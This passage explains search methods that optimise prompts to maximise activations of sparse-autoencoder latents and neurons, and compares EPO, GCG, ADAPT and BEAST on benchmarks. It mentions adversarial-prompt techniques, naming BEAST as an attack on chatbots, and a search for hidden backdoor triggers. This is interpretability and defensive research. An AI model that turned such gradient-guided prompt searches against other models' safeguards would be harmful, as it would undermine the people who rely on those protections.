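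The missing prompts are easy to save. The search already computes activation and fluency for every candidate, so a program can keep a running list of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both. EPO would still not generate new candidates from the prompts that no λ selects, so it would find fewer prompts of that kind, but the list would include the ones it did find.

### One fixed penalty

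The simplest alternative to EPO is to fix one λ. All the compute then goes into a single trade-off, and there is only one result to interpret. With EPO's budget, a single prompt could have 256 children per round instead of 32. A fixed λ makes sense for a batch of similar features if a few trial runs have already shown which value works. Jones and colleagues used preset weights in ARCA, whose search could stop as soon as its target score passed a threshold.

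A fixed penalty also acts on the random starting prompt, where it may get in the way. Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG with λ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 latents, most of them difficult. One hope was that a preference for fluent text would keep the search out of poor local optima. Instead, higher penalties lowered the activations across the whole set. (Whether they made the prompts easier to interpret is a separate matter.)

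### A hard limit

Another option is to maximise the activation among prompts whose cross-entropy is below a limit τ. Unlike λ, a limit in nats means the same thing for every feature, and a researcher can calibrate it on real text. This method can also return prompts that no value of λ selects, such as the "EX'd" prompt.

A hard limit is difficult to use from the first round. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 average at least ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, whatever model scores them. With a limit of 6 nats, the program would reject almost every early candidate and could not rank the rejected ones by how close they came. Starting from real text avoids this, but the search may still need to pass through a less fluent prompt to reach a better one.

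Studies therefore more often apply the limit to the finished prompts. Graham and colleagues report the strongest prompt between 3 and 9 nats, and Thompson and colleagues, in their main table of neurons, report the strongest with a perplexity below 100. For the layer-12 neuron, the strongest prompt is HELSTON (activation 4.95) under a perplexity limit of 100, MORESTON (5.11) under a limit of 6 nats, and WESTINGTON (6.75) in the band from 3 to 9 nats. The last activation is 36% higher than the first, so activations from studies with different limits aren't comparable.

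A sharp limit also treats prompts with nearly equal perplexity very differently. The MORESTON prompt exceeds the limit of 100 by only 6, which is 0.06 nats.

### A penalty with a threshold and a schedule

ADAPT, the method by Cardoso and colleagues, spares prompts with a cross-entropy below its threshold τ, and its penalty on the others grows during the run. In round t, the score is

f − λ_t max(0, H − τ), with λ_t = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s(t − t_mid))).

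The weight λ_t follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, rises fastest in round t_mid and levels off near λ_max. The parameter s sets how abrupt the rise is. Cardoso and colleagues used a λ_max of 3 and ran 25 rounds after an initial search that builds the starting prompts. With t_mid at 13 and s at 0.5, for example, the weight would be 0.007 in round 1, 0.14 in round 7, 1.5 in round 13, 2.86 in round 19 and 2.99 in round 25.

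The threshold makes the choice of λ matter much less. On the layer-12 frontier, with τ set to 4.8 nats (one standard deviation above the average for real text of that length), the first three prompts are below the threshold and have no penalty, so the one with the highest activation, MORESTON, scores best of the three. It also scores higher than the four less fluent prompts whenever λ is above 0.54. As λ grows, the penalty approaches a hard limit at τ.

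A large λ would cause the same problem as a hard limit in the early rounds, so it makes sense to combine the threshold with a schedule that raises λ from near zero. At first, the search can look for tokens that activate the feature and ignore how odd the text is. As λ grows, the penalty favours more fluent versions. This works only if single token swaps can make the text fluent without losing the activation, which may not be possible for a strong prompt found early.

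A program that implements the schedule has to store activation and cross-entropy separately, because scores from different rounds aren't comparable. With the example settings and τ at 4, a prompt with an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 9 scores 9.96 in round 1 and −4.96 in round 25. If the program kept the old score, a more fluent prompt could never replace this one. Setting s to 0 turns the schedule off and fixes the weight at λ_max/2, not λ_max. ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, not the highest score, so the penalty affects which prompts survive but not the final choice among them.

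ADAPT's schedule ends at one trade-off between activation and fluency, so its λ_max must still suit the feature's scale. EPO is the better choice for a new kind of feature because it shows the available trade-offs before the researcher has to pick one. Once the researcher knows the scale and a sensible threshold, a schedule can put more of the compute into the kind of prompt they want.

### How to read a frontier

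A frontier is easiest to read as a graph of activation against cross-entropy. Perplexity is less suitable for the horizontal axis because the few least fluent prompts would take up most of the graph.

Steep steps are worth reading first, especially when the two prompts differ by only one token. For the layer-27 neuron, "I think Jace is the best." has an activation of −0.11. Replacing the full stop with "m" raises the activation to 2.27 and reduces fluency by only 0.15 nats. Comparing the prompts shows that the neuron depends on the last token, which neither prompt could show alone.

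Some frontiers have a knee, a point after which extra nats add much less activation. The layer-17 neuron's knee is at the "Theatre™" prompt. The step to that prompt gains 1.7 activation per nat, and the next step gains only 0.57. The layer-12 frontier has no clear knee before its last step, so a rule of always reporting the knee would be hard to apply there.

Prompts at the flat end can still reveal something new. The layer-17 neuron's three strongest prompts contain text like "The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA" instead of the advertising slogan. The CW, ABC and USA are all American television networks. Activation rises only from 3.18 to 3.62 while perplexity rises from 148 to 7,854, but the change of wording suggests that the neuron can activate strongly without marketing language. Reporting only the most fluent strong prompt would leave this out.

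Making a prompt more fluent doesn't always make a latent easier to interpret. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, a latent for warnings about explicit material seemed to depend only on the few tokens just before it activated. The researchers could easily have raised the penalty to make the rest of the prompt more fluent, but found that the extra text didn't help them interpret the latent. For the latent with the repetitive "quite" prompts, they instead showed the most fluent and least activating ones.

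One can also fix the allowed loss of activation, rather than the limit on fluency, and look for the most fluent prompt. Thompson and colleagues did this for random directions in Pythia-12B, 50 in each of seven layers. They measured the loss as the drop below the best alignment found, in standard deviations over random prompts. With an allowed drop of three standard deviations, the cross-entropies of the resulting prompts were distributed much like those of real text. This method makes it easier to average over many features, because their frontiers don't have to cover the same range of fluency.

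### Which prompt to report

If a study needs one prompt per feature, the most defensible choice is the prompt with the highest activation among those whose cross-entropy is below a limit calibrated on real text and fixed before the search. Choosing the limit afterwards makes it too easy to pick the prompt that fits a favoured explanation. The report should give the prompt's activation along with its cross-entropy, its length, the limit and the model used to measure fluency, because the activation means little without the other details.

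When examining one feature closely, it is better to show several prompts: the one below the limit, the strongest one overall and any pair separated by a steep step. The reader can then judge the trade-off from examples. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat program for planning problems with competing goals, illustrates the benefit with a courier service. The plan with the least delivery delay had a total of 144 minutes of delay and 381 minutes of travel to pickups. Another plan had 158 minutes of delay and 350 minutes of travel. A planner can easily decide whether 14 more minutes of delay are worth 31 fewer minutes of travel, but would find it much harder to choose the right weights in advance.

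## Starting points and larger edits that escape local optima

Two runs of the same search on the same feature can end with very different prompts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases like "for example", using a different random start each time. The highest activation was 2.4 in the worst run and 10.2 in the best. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6 across runs.

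Only activations above 5 point clearly to examples, so a researcher who had done only the worst run would have learned very little about the neuron. Thompson and colleagues computed the frontier for each of six other neurons from a single run, so they may have missed much better prompts for some of those too.

Different starting prompts explain only part of the variation. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 latents, most of them difficult. Among the three runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 20% of the latent's activation on the best dataset example. GCG draws its candidates at random, so two runs can accept different swaps in the first round and diverge further from there.

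### Why single swaps get stuck

A prompt is a local optimum if no single allowed edit improves it, even though better prompts exist. Thompson and colleagues say that words made of two tokens often cause this when the search also optimises fluency. Replacing only one of the two tokens produces a non-word, which makes the prompt much less fluent, and the activation may not rise enough to compensate.

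Suppose a feature responds to woodwind instruments, and the prompt contains "trombone", which the tokeniser splits into "tromb" and "one". The search would do better with "clarinet", split into "clar" and "inet". The numbers below are invented.

| Word in the prompt | Activation | Nats per token | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trombone" | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.60 |
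| "clarone" | 3.2 | 4.6 | −1.4 | 2.74 |
| "trombinet" | 3.1 | 4.6 | −1.5 | 2.64 |
| "clarinet" | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.60 |

When λ is 1, both single swaps lower the score, so a search that accepts only improvements stays at "trombone". When λ is 0.1, the swap to "clarone" raises the score, and one more swap gives "clarinet". In EPO, a slot with a small penalty can therefore hold "clarone" until one of its children contains "clarinet" and replaces the texts in the slots with larger penalties.

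Even if "inet" is on the shortlist, the search still has only about a 0.5% chance per round of drawing the swap that puts it at the right position, because it makes 32 draws from 6,144 possible swaps.

Testing all pairs of swaps would take too long. There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 positions and 512² ways to fill them, which gives 17.3 million candidates. At the speed of Thompson and colleagues' runs, testing them all would take about 12.5 hours, compared with 16 seconds for all the single swaps.

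Changing many tokens at random doesn't work well either, so a larger edit is useful only if some method makes the new tokens fit together. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, searched for prompts that make a model perform a task, such as translating into classical Chinese. They considered proposing new tokens for every position at once, but such proposals are often rejected because changing many tokens together tends to make the prompt much worse. They therefore changed one position at a time and applied each accepted change before moving to the next.

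### Random tokens, real text and seed phrases

A better starting point can reduce the number of difficult changes a search must make. Random tokens are the simplest choice and require no assumptions about the feature, but they are far from readable text. EPO then has to increase both activation and fluency through single-token swaps.

Text written by the model is more fluent and equally easy to get. In their benchmark, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG from the same six starting prompts on every latent. On average, starting from a text the model had written led to the highest final activation, and starting from a string of random tokens led to the lowest. They then compared these two starts on the 50 mostly difficult latents, and the model-written one did better in 62% of comparisons.

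This is fairly weak evidence for model-written starts in general. It compares only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they were the best and worst of six, and the 50 latents came from the larger set used to choose those prompts. If each latent counts once, 62% is 31 wins to 19, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The result does show that a good start is far from guaranteeing a win.

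Passages from a corpus give more varied starts. For each latent in ContextBench, Graham and colleagues started EPO from three strings from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Kalikman and colleagues also started from real text when they rewrote sentences to make them harder to translate. The search then begins with a grammatical sentence, so the fluency penalty only has to keep it from gradually drifting into gibberish.

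Random passages are a safer starting point than a feature's best dataset example when exploring an unfamiliar feature. The best example already has a high activation, but a search that starts there may return only small variations on it, which would add little to what the corpus already shows.

The search can also start from a phrase related to the target. Saini and colleagues used EPO to find prompts that make chatbots less likely to flatter users, invent facts or prefer short-term rewards. They report that starting from a relevant phrase instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. One run from random tokens produced "Ikea Good Donation show indicators -> namely suicides". The results below show the share of unwanted answers before and after optimisation for some of the seeded runs.

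| Seed phrase | Optimised prompt | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation." | "000 I will provide an accurate and detailed" | 72% → 54% |
| "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." | "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions" | 71% → 52% |
| "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence." | "Let's examine the process step by step." | 72% → 59% |

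The first two optimised prompts keep much of their seed's wording. This is a problem for interpreting a feature, though not for finding a prompt that works. If a researcher starts from "objective evaluation" and the result mentions an evaluation, the word may remain only because nothing in the search favoured removing it. Checking whether the feature depends on the word requires runs from unrelated starting points.

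*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that reproduce edits to a model's knowledge, starts from a sequence of distinct whole words, a middle ground between random tokens and a sentence. The sequence must stay the same after being decoded into text and tokenised again.

A search works on tokens, and it can build sequences that the tokeniser would never produce from text. For example, it might put "exam" and "ple" next to each other, although the tokeniser would read "example" as a single token. The activation then comes from an input that the model would never receive as ordinary text. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* discards such candidates throughout the search, and draws four times as many candidates as it needs so that enough remain to test.

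### Insertions and deletions

In the original version of EPO, prompts have a fixed length, although Thompson and colleagues note that the algorithm does not require this. They suggest using insertions and deletions to escape local optima.

A deletion can make a change that would otherwise take several swaps. Suppose the score is the activation at the last token, a prompt ends in "for example the", and the feature would activate more strongly if "example" came last. Deleting "the" does this in one edit. With swaps alone, the search can change "the" to "example", but the prompt then ends in "for example example". Replacing the first "example" with "for" gives "for for example", where the first "for" may no longer fit.

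A program can also test every single-token deletion, since a 12-token prompt has only 12. A deletion can remove an odd word that makes the text less fluent and adds nothing to the activation. But deletions alone would soon use up the text, so the search also needs insertions.

An insertion adds a token without overwriting one that already helps. The program picks a position, samples a token from the model's predictions for that position, and shifts the rest of the prompt one place right. If a prompt contains "clar", an insertion can add "inet" after it without replacing the next word.

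Both edits change the prompt's length, so the search needs limits to stop it from padding a prompt with predictable words. Cardoso and colleagues kept prompts between 8 and 15 tokens when they tested EPO. Half of the edits were gradient-guided swaps, 20% were swaps sampled from the model, 15% were insertions and 15% were deletions. These operations came from Thompson and Sklar's FLRT.

### Swaps sampled from the model's predictions

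A model-sampled swap replaces a token with one sampled from the model's next-token probabilities, given the preceding text. The forward pass that scored the prompt already computed these probabilities for every position, so the program only has to choose a position and draw a token.

This kind of swap is good at completing words. In the invented example, suppose the search has reached "clarone" and the model gives "inet" a probability of 0.5 after "clar". Each candidate has a 1 in 12 chance of changing the right position and, if it does, a 1 in 2 chance of drawing "inet". With 32 candidates, the chance that at least one contains "clarinet" is about 74%, compared with 0.5% for draws from the gradient shortlist.

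Model-sampled swaps don't depend on the feature, so most of them don't raise its activation unless it responds to predictable text. They also depend only on the text before the chosen position, so the new token may clash with what follows. Re-scoring the whole prompt removes the bad candidates, but each one still takes a forward pass.

Gradient-guided and model-sampled swaps have roughly opposite strengths. A gradient-guided swap can propose an unlikely word that activates the feature, and a model-sampled swap can then repair the text that follows it. The search has to either keep the less fluent prompt until it is repaired or make both changes in one candidate.

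### Beam search and the "foo foo foo" problem

Beam search avoids much of this repair work by writing a prompt from left to right. It keeps several partial prompts, called the beam, instead of only the best one. In each round, it samples several next tokens for each prompt in the beam, appends each one to a copy of that prompt, scores the longer prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

BEAST, a 2024 attack on chatbots, builds prompts one token at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones after each round. When Cardoso and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents, they kept 128 prompts and tried 32 next tokens for each, for 4,096 candidates per round. Ten rounds gave prompts of ten tokens. The method uses no gradients, and the same forward pass both scores a prompt and gives the probabilities for its next token.

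A search that only appends tokens can get stuck in a local optimum. Cardoso and colleagues illustrated this with a latent that activates only on "foo", a placeholder name used by programmers. Suppose the score is the activation at the last token, and "the placeholder variable foo" would activate the latent more strongly than "foo" alone. To reach this prompt, the search must first keep "the", "the placeholder" and "the placeholder variable", which all score zero. Meanwhile, any prompt that ends in "foo" scores high, and only appending another "foo" keeps the score high in the next round, so the beam fills up with "foo foo foo".

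Insertions in the middle solve this. The search can start with "foo" and add "variable" before it, then "placeholder" and then "the", while "foo", the measured token, stays at the end. Each addition can be judged by whether it raises the feature's activation on "foo".

Scoring a prompt by its highest activation at any token would remove the pressure to repeat "foo", but the search would still need to insert text before "foo" to build a better context.

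### Keeping weaker prompts on purpose

A search can also leave a local optimum by temporarily keeping a worse prompt. EPO's restarts sometimes do this, because they keep only the prompt that scores best under a randomly drawn penalty.

Kalikman and colleagues used a gradient-guided beam search that tested 64 single-token swaps for each of about 50 texts in the beam. It kept the highest-scoring candidates plus 15 others chosen at random, so that the beam would not fill up with copies of one text. It also froze any position that had changed in the previous two rounds, because the search could otherwise keep swapping the same few tokens back and forth.

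A random survivor has only one round to produce something better, unless it is lucky enough to be drawn again. Zhou and Ou used a more systematic method called parallel tempering. They ran several searches at different temperatures T, each trying to lower a number U that they call the energy. The energy is low when a prompt is fluent and makes the model give the desired answers. Leaving aside a correction for how the swaps are proposed, a search accepts a swap that raises the energy by ΔU with probability

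e^(−ΔU/T).

If ΔU is 3, the probability is 5% at a temperature of 1 and 37% at a temperature of 3. The hotter search therefore passes through bad prompts much more easily, while the colder one refines good ones. From time to time, the program checks whether to swap the prompts of two searches at neighbouring temperatures. It always swaps them if the hotter search has the lower-energy prompt, and sometimes swaps them otherwise.

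One test searched for a prompt that would make Qwen2.5-7B complete a line of poetry. A single search stayed near a wrong completion, but parallel tempering found the correct line. A researcher could apply the method to a feature by using the negative of the score f − λH as the energy. One poem is not much evidence that this would help, and Zhou and Ou say their method requires a lot of computation.

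### EPO-Assist: rewriting by a chatbot

Graham and colleagues instead let other language models make the larger edits. Their EPO-Assist method runs ordinary EPO, pausing every 50 rounds to send GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation.

GPT-4o receives instructions to look for patterns in the strongest prompts, ignore the weak ones and write new examples of about the same length. Some of the new examples must be grammatical paraphrases of strong prompts, and at least one should stay close to the best. The others should test different ideas about what activates the feature. The program adds the new examples to the population, and EPO continues to refine them with gradients.

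GPT-4o can replace a whole phrase at once. For example, if the best prompts are gibberish containing the names of several dead film stars, it can write a sentence about film stars that single swaps might never reach. The search keeps the sentence only if it scores well, so a wrong guess does little harm.

GPT-4o sees the prompts but not a description of the feature or any dataset examples. Its suggestions therefore depend on what EPO has already found, and may be poor if the population is poor. GPT-4o may also favour familiar subjects over strange but informative patterns. Measuring activations catches suggestions that don't work, but the suggestions may still be too narrow.

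The choice of chatbot affects the results. In the story task, where the search rewrites one sentence to change the model's next word, Graham and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o. The average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38 nats, but the average improvement in the logit gap also fell, from 2.18 to 1.71. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote fluent sentences, while GPT-4o stayed closer to the prompts that EPO had found.

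### EPO-Inpainting: refilling the weak parts

EPO-Inpainting makes larger edits without asking a chatbot to guess the pattern. Every 15 rounds, the program measures the activation at each token in a prompt and freezes the top 25%. It also freezes each remaining token with 25% probability, to preserve some of the sentence's structure. It then masks the rest, and a second model fills in the masked tokens.

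That model is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens in a text. It can therefore use the words on both sides of a gap, while an ordinary model-sampled swap uses only the words before it.

In a 36-token prompt, the program freezes the nine most activating tokens and about seven others on average. LLaDA then rewrites the remaining 20 or so tokens at once, far more than a series of single swaps could change without passing through gibberish. Graham and colleagues compare this to letting EPO explore freely and regularly bringing the result back to fluent text.

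The weak point is the rule for choosing which tokens to keep, because a token's own activation can differ from its contribution to the highest activation in the prompt. In the theatre prompt for the layer-17 neuron, the peak comes at the end but depends on much earlier words. If those words have low activations, the program may mask them and lose the effect. The random freezing protects only a quarter of them.

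Replacing tokens, as Thompson and colleagues did for finished prompts, would test their importance more directly but would take extra forward passes. EPO-Inpainting also needs an activation for every token, so Graham and colleagues could not apply it to the story task.

### ADAPT: separate groups of prompts

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to keep several different attempts going, where EPO tends to settle on versions of one prompt. It proceeds as follows:

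1. Start several independent beam searches, each from its own set of single tokens. Build longer prompts by appending tokens and by inserting them in the middle.
2. Take the best prompts from any round of each beam search. Prompts from the same beam search form a group.
3. In each round, choose between gradient-guided and model-sampled swaps at random. If some prompts are still too short, use insertions instead of model-sampled swaps.
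4. Score the candidates and fill two kinds of slot. Guaranteed slots hold the best prompts that each group has found so far, and free slots go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best.
5. Return the surviving prompt with the highest activation.

In the published tests, ADAPT used three groups with two guaranteed slots each. It also had four free slots when the next round used gradients and 14 when the next round used model-sampled swaps, because those swaps take less computation.

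Guaranteed slots stop a strong group from eliminating a weak one. Suppose group A's best score rises from 10 to 10.5 in one round, while group B's rises from 4 to 6. A search that compared only the final scores would give every slot to A. ADAPT gives B's candidate priority for a free slot because its improvement is larger. ADAPT also limits each group to twice its proportional share, so no group can take all the free slots.

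The groups also make the results easier to interpret. If two groups reach the same subject from different starting points, that is better evidence about the latent than ten related prompts from one EPO run. The user can choose a round after which all prompts compete together, but this makes the results less independent.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents tested. Cardoso and colleagues did not test the method with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the beam search, the mixed swaps or the groups. The beam search seems likely to have contributed, because BEAST and GCG tended to fail on different latents.

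### Running costs

The helper models add little to the running time because the program rarely calls them. Graham and colleagues measured 6.8 seconds per GPT-4o call, 0.55 seconds per LLaDA refill, and 1.05 seconds per round of EPO. The table uses these measurements to estimate the time for one run from one starting prompt.

| Search | Model studied | Graphics card | Main rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
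| EPO, 12 tokens | Pythia-12B | RTX A6000 | 300 | 200 seconds |
| EPO, 36 tokens | Gemma 2 2B | RTX A6000 | 150 | 158 seconds |
| EPO-Assist, 36 tokens | Gemma 2 2B | RTX A6000 | 150 | 178 seconds |
| EPO-Inpainting, 36 tokens | Gemma 2 2B | RTX A6000 | 150 | 163 seconds |
| ADAPT, 10 tokens | Gemma 2 2B | A40 | 25 | 80 seconds |

EPO-Assist therefore takes about 13% longer than EPO, and EPO-Inpainting about 3.5% longer. EPO-Assist also needs access to a commercial model. Peak memory stayed below about 20 GB in all of Graham and colleagues' experiments. ADAPT's shorter time doesn't show that it is more efficient, because its prompts are much shorter and it ran on a different card.

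### How many independent runs to make

The number of runs needed depends on how often a run succeeds. If each run has probability p of finding a good prompt, the probability that at least one of n independent runs finds one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The times below assume 200 seconds per run.

| Share of runs that succeed | Runs for a 95% chance of success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 17 minutes |
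| 1 in 4 | 11 | 37 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 97 minutes |

The share of runs that do well isn't known in advance, and Thompson and colleagues' range of 2.4 to 10.2 doesn't show how many of their 60 runs did. But the first few runs give some indication. If the two or three strongest have similar activations and similar subjects, another run is less likely to find a much stronger prompt or a different subject. If one run reaches a much higher activation than the others, good prompts are probably hard to find, and there may be better ones.

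If all runs are independent and use the same settings, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating the best of the previous n. That is 17% after five runs, 9% after ten and 5% after 19. These probabilities don't predict how large the improvement would be.

Five runs are a reasonable minimum for a first look at a feature, and 10 to 20 are better if a conclusion depends on the result. Published studies have often used fewer. Graham and colleagues used three starts per latent, while Zhou and Ou took the best of ten runs in their simpler tests. ADAPT's three groups count roughly as three attempts because they don't compete for their guaranteed slots, so a few runs of ADAPT may be enough. EPO's eight slots don't count as separate attempts because their prompts usually have a common ancestor.

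It makes sense to vary the starting points as well as the random draws, for example by starting some runs from random tokens and others from corpus passages. Several short runs often use compute better than one long run. When Graham and colleagues searched for hidden triggers, they found no benefit in going beyond 50 rounds, so they used the time for more runs. Even with the extra runs, the searches failed on passwords of several tokens. Longer runs are more useful for improving fluency.

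Comparisons between features or methods should use the same number of runs for each, because the best of 20 runs will usually beat the best of five even if nothing else differs. A study should also report the number of runs and how much the best activation varied between them.

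## How the search methods compare in tests

Two benchmarks have compared these methods on SAE latents, with opposite results for EPO and GCG. EPO did far better than GCG on ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026. In the tests Cardoso and colleagues ran for ADAPT, GCG did better, though by a smaller margin. The two groups gave the methods different shares of compute, and they disagree about whether fluency matters.

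### ContextBench: scores within a fluency band

ContextBench contains 205 latents, but its detailed tables cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. Graham and colleagues picked these by hand from layer 15 upwards. They grouped the latents by how often each is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or longer stretches of text. Each property has three levels, which gives 27 groups, and almost every group has at least two latents.

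A prompt's score is the latent's highest activation at any token in the prompt, divided by its activation on its best dataset example. Prompts count only if they fall between 3 and 9 nats per token. This range includes some gibberish and excludes some ordinary text. The table shows how often one method's best prompt scored higher than another's.

| Comparison | Share of latents won | 95% interval | Share if a missing prompt counts as a loss |
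|---|---|---|---|
| EPO beats dataset examples | 95.9% | 91.8–99.0% | 95.1% |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 86.2–97.5% | 93.1% |
| EPO beats GPT-4o | 97.3% | 93.2–100% | 97.1% |
| GCG beats dataset examples | 68.8% | 58.0–79.2% | 54.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats EPO | 60.0% | 50.5–69.6% | 59.8% |
| EPO-Assist beats EPO | 57.0% | 47.4–66.3% | 56.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats EPO-Assist | 56.0% | 46.0–65.7% | 55.9% |

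Graham and colleagues publish both sets of percentages without explaining the difference, but the numbers fit two ways of handling latents for which a method has no prompt in the band. The first column of results would leave those latents out, and the last column would count them as losses for that method. For example, EPO's win rate over GCG matches 73 of 79 latents in the first column and 95 of 102 in the last.

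The choice hardly affects EPO, which has an acceptable prompt for 101 latents, but it matters for GCG, which has no acceptable prompt for 22 latents. GCG's win rate against the dataset examples falls from 68.8% to 54.9%, which is close to even.

EPO's lead over GCG and the dataset examples is far too large to be chance. The evidence that its two improved versions outperform EPO is much weaker. EPO-Inpainting won on 60 latents, lost on 37 and tied on three. If it and EPO were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur between 2% and 3% of the time. EPO-Assist won on 57 and lost on 38, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the confidence interval for its win rate includes 50%. There is even less evidence that EPO-Inpainting is better than EPO-Assist. These calculations treat the latents as a random sample, although Graham and colleagues chose ones they found interesting.

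All three versions of EPO score higher on latents that respond to a wide vocabulary, while the dataset examples and GPT-4o score low regardless of vocabulary. This may be because a search can put several of the words that activate a latent into one prompt, which ordinary text rarely does. If a latent responds to only one word, the search has less to gain after finding it.

### A dataset example with a score of 35

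Scores for each latent are divided by the activation of its best dataset example, so that example should score exactly 1. But the dataset examples' scores range from −1.77 to 35.38.

The most likely explanation is that the two numbers in the ratio come from different calculations. Neuronpedia, the source of the dataset examples, stores an activation for each. If Graham and colleagues divided by the stored value but measured the examples again with their own code, any difference in scaling or in how the threshold is applied would distort the ratio. The negative scores also support this explanation, since a stored activation can't be negative. The dot-product scores in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* have a similar mismatch with Neuronpedia's activations.

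The problem may affect only a few latents. The score of 35 comes from a group of just two, the only one of the 27 groups in which the dataset examples have the highest average of any method. Another group contains a dataset example with a score of 11.19.

A wrong divisor has little effect on the win rates. It multiplies every method's score for that latent by the same factor, so the order stays the same as long as the divisor is positive. The averages are less reliable. EPO's prompts in the band average 3.11 times the dataset maximum, compared with 3.56 for EPO-Assist, 3.79 for EPO-Inpainting and 2.11 for GCG. EPO's highest score is 27, but the tables don't show whether that prompt activates the latent unusually strongly or the divisor is too small.

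### How strong the baselines are

Beating the best dataset example is easier when the dataset is small. Neuronpedia's page for a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B lists a dataset of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. If the pages for later layers use datasets of similar size, EPO's 95% comes from comparisons with a fairly small sample of text.

Thompson and colleagues used their random directions in Pythia-12B to compare EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens, about 21 times as many. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest alignments. When they counted only EPO prompts below 6 nats, the scan did slightly better. Random directions may favour the corpus, because they don't correspond to any particular kind of text that a search could exploit. For the layer-10 neuron that responds to "for example", EPO still beat a scan of 500 million tokens, and its prompts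 at 4 nats had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any in the corpus. EPO's advantage over a large corpus therefore seems to depend on the target.

The other baseline is GPT-4o, which received each latent's dataset examples and its Neuronpedia description, and wrote about six texts per latent. Its texts in the band have an average activation of only 0.45 times the dataset maximum. Without the band, this average rises to 0.68, so the band excluded some texts with higher activations, but EPO's average without the band is 3.33.

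EPO measures the activation of every candidate, but GPT-4o never saw the activations of its own texts, so it could not learn from its mistakes. In one case, it followed a misleading Neuronpedia description of a latent that mostly responds to the number "1". The result gives little evidence of what a chatbot could do with the same feedback, and GPT-4o is also much weaker than the chatbots of late 2026.

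The closest thing to a repeat with a newer model is *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5 proposed four explanations of a latent, wrote texts to test each one, read the resulting activations and revised the explanations. These tests showed that one latent in Gemma 2 2B activates on programming terms for locks but not on "He turned the lock on the door".

The next test measured how reliably each explanation led to new text that activates the latent. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, with ten latents per layer. The comparison column gives the results for explanations that GPT-5 wrote from the dataset examples in one attempt.

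| Layer | One attempt | With tests and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Feedback clearly helps a chatbot write activating text. But Han and colleagues didn't run EPO or GCG on the same latents, so the claim that gradient searches beat chatbots still rests on ContextBench's comparison with GPT-4o, an old model that worked without feedback.

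### ADAPT's benchmark: activation alone

Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers between layer 3 and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. To get a varied set, they used the same three properties as ContextBench, but calculated them from Neuronpedia's statistics and sampled the latents instead of choosing them by hand. They ranked prompts only by activation at the last token, ignoring readability. The table shows how often one method reached a higher activation than another.

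| Comparison | Share of latents won |
|---|---|
| ADAPT beats BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT beats EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT beats GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG beats EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG beats BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST beats EPO | 50.2% |

With this many latents, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so ADAPT's lead over every other method and GCG's lead over EPO are both reliable. BEAST and EPO are tied.

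GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues ranked each prompt against a latent's top 15 dataset examples and counted a place near the top five as a success. By this measure, ADAPT succeeded on many latents where GCG failed, while the reverse was rare.

GCG and EPO had equal budgets in this test. Each kept six prompts and tried 32 candidates per prompt for 50 rounds, a total of 9,600 candidates. BEAST tested 40,960, but its candidates take less computation because they need no gradients. ADAPT ran only 25 rounds after its initial beam search, which starts from 5,000 short sequences. The benchmark therefore compares GCG and EPO fairly, but its comparison of ADAPT with the other methods is less exact.

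### Why the two rankings disagree

The two studies used the names "EPO" and "GCG" for rather different searches.

| | ContextBench | ADAPT's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) |
| Activation counted | Highest at any token | Last token |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| EPO | 3 runs, 8 prompts each | 1 run, 6 prompts |
| GCG | 3 runs, 1 prompt each | 6 prompts, optimised separately |
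| Fluency filter | 3 to 9 nats | None |
| Result | EPO wins on 92.4% | GCG wins on 63.2% |

GCG has no fluency penalty, and only 124 of its 306 prompts in ContextBench fall in the filter's band. This can't fully explain why GCG scores lower than EPO, because the gap hardly changes when the filter is removed. When Graham and colleagues counted every prompt, GCG's average score was 2.18 and EPO's was 3.33, though the faulty divisors may have affected these averages.

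The division of compute among attempts is probably more important. A run of EPO counts as roughly one attempt at finding a strong prompt, so both methods had three attempts per latent in ContextBench, while in ADAPT's benchmark GCG had six and EPO had one. Cardoso and colleagues give the same explanation for EPO's poor result.

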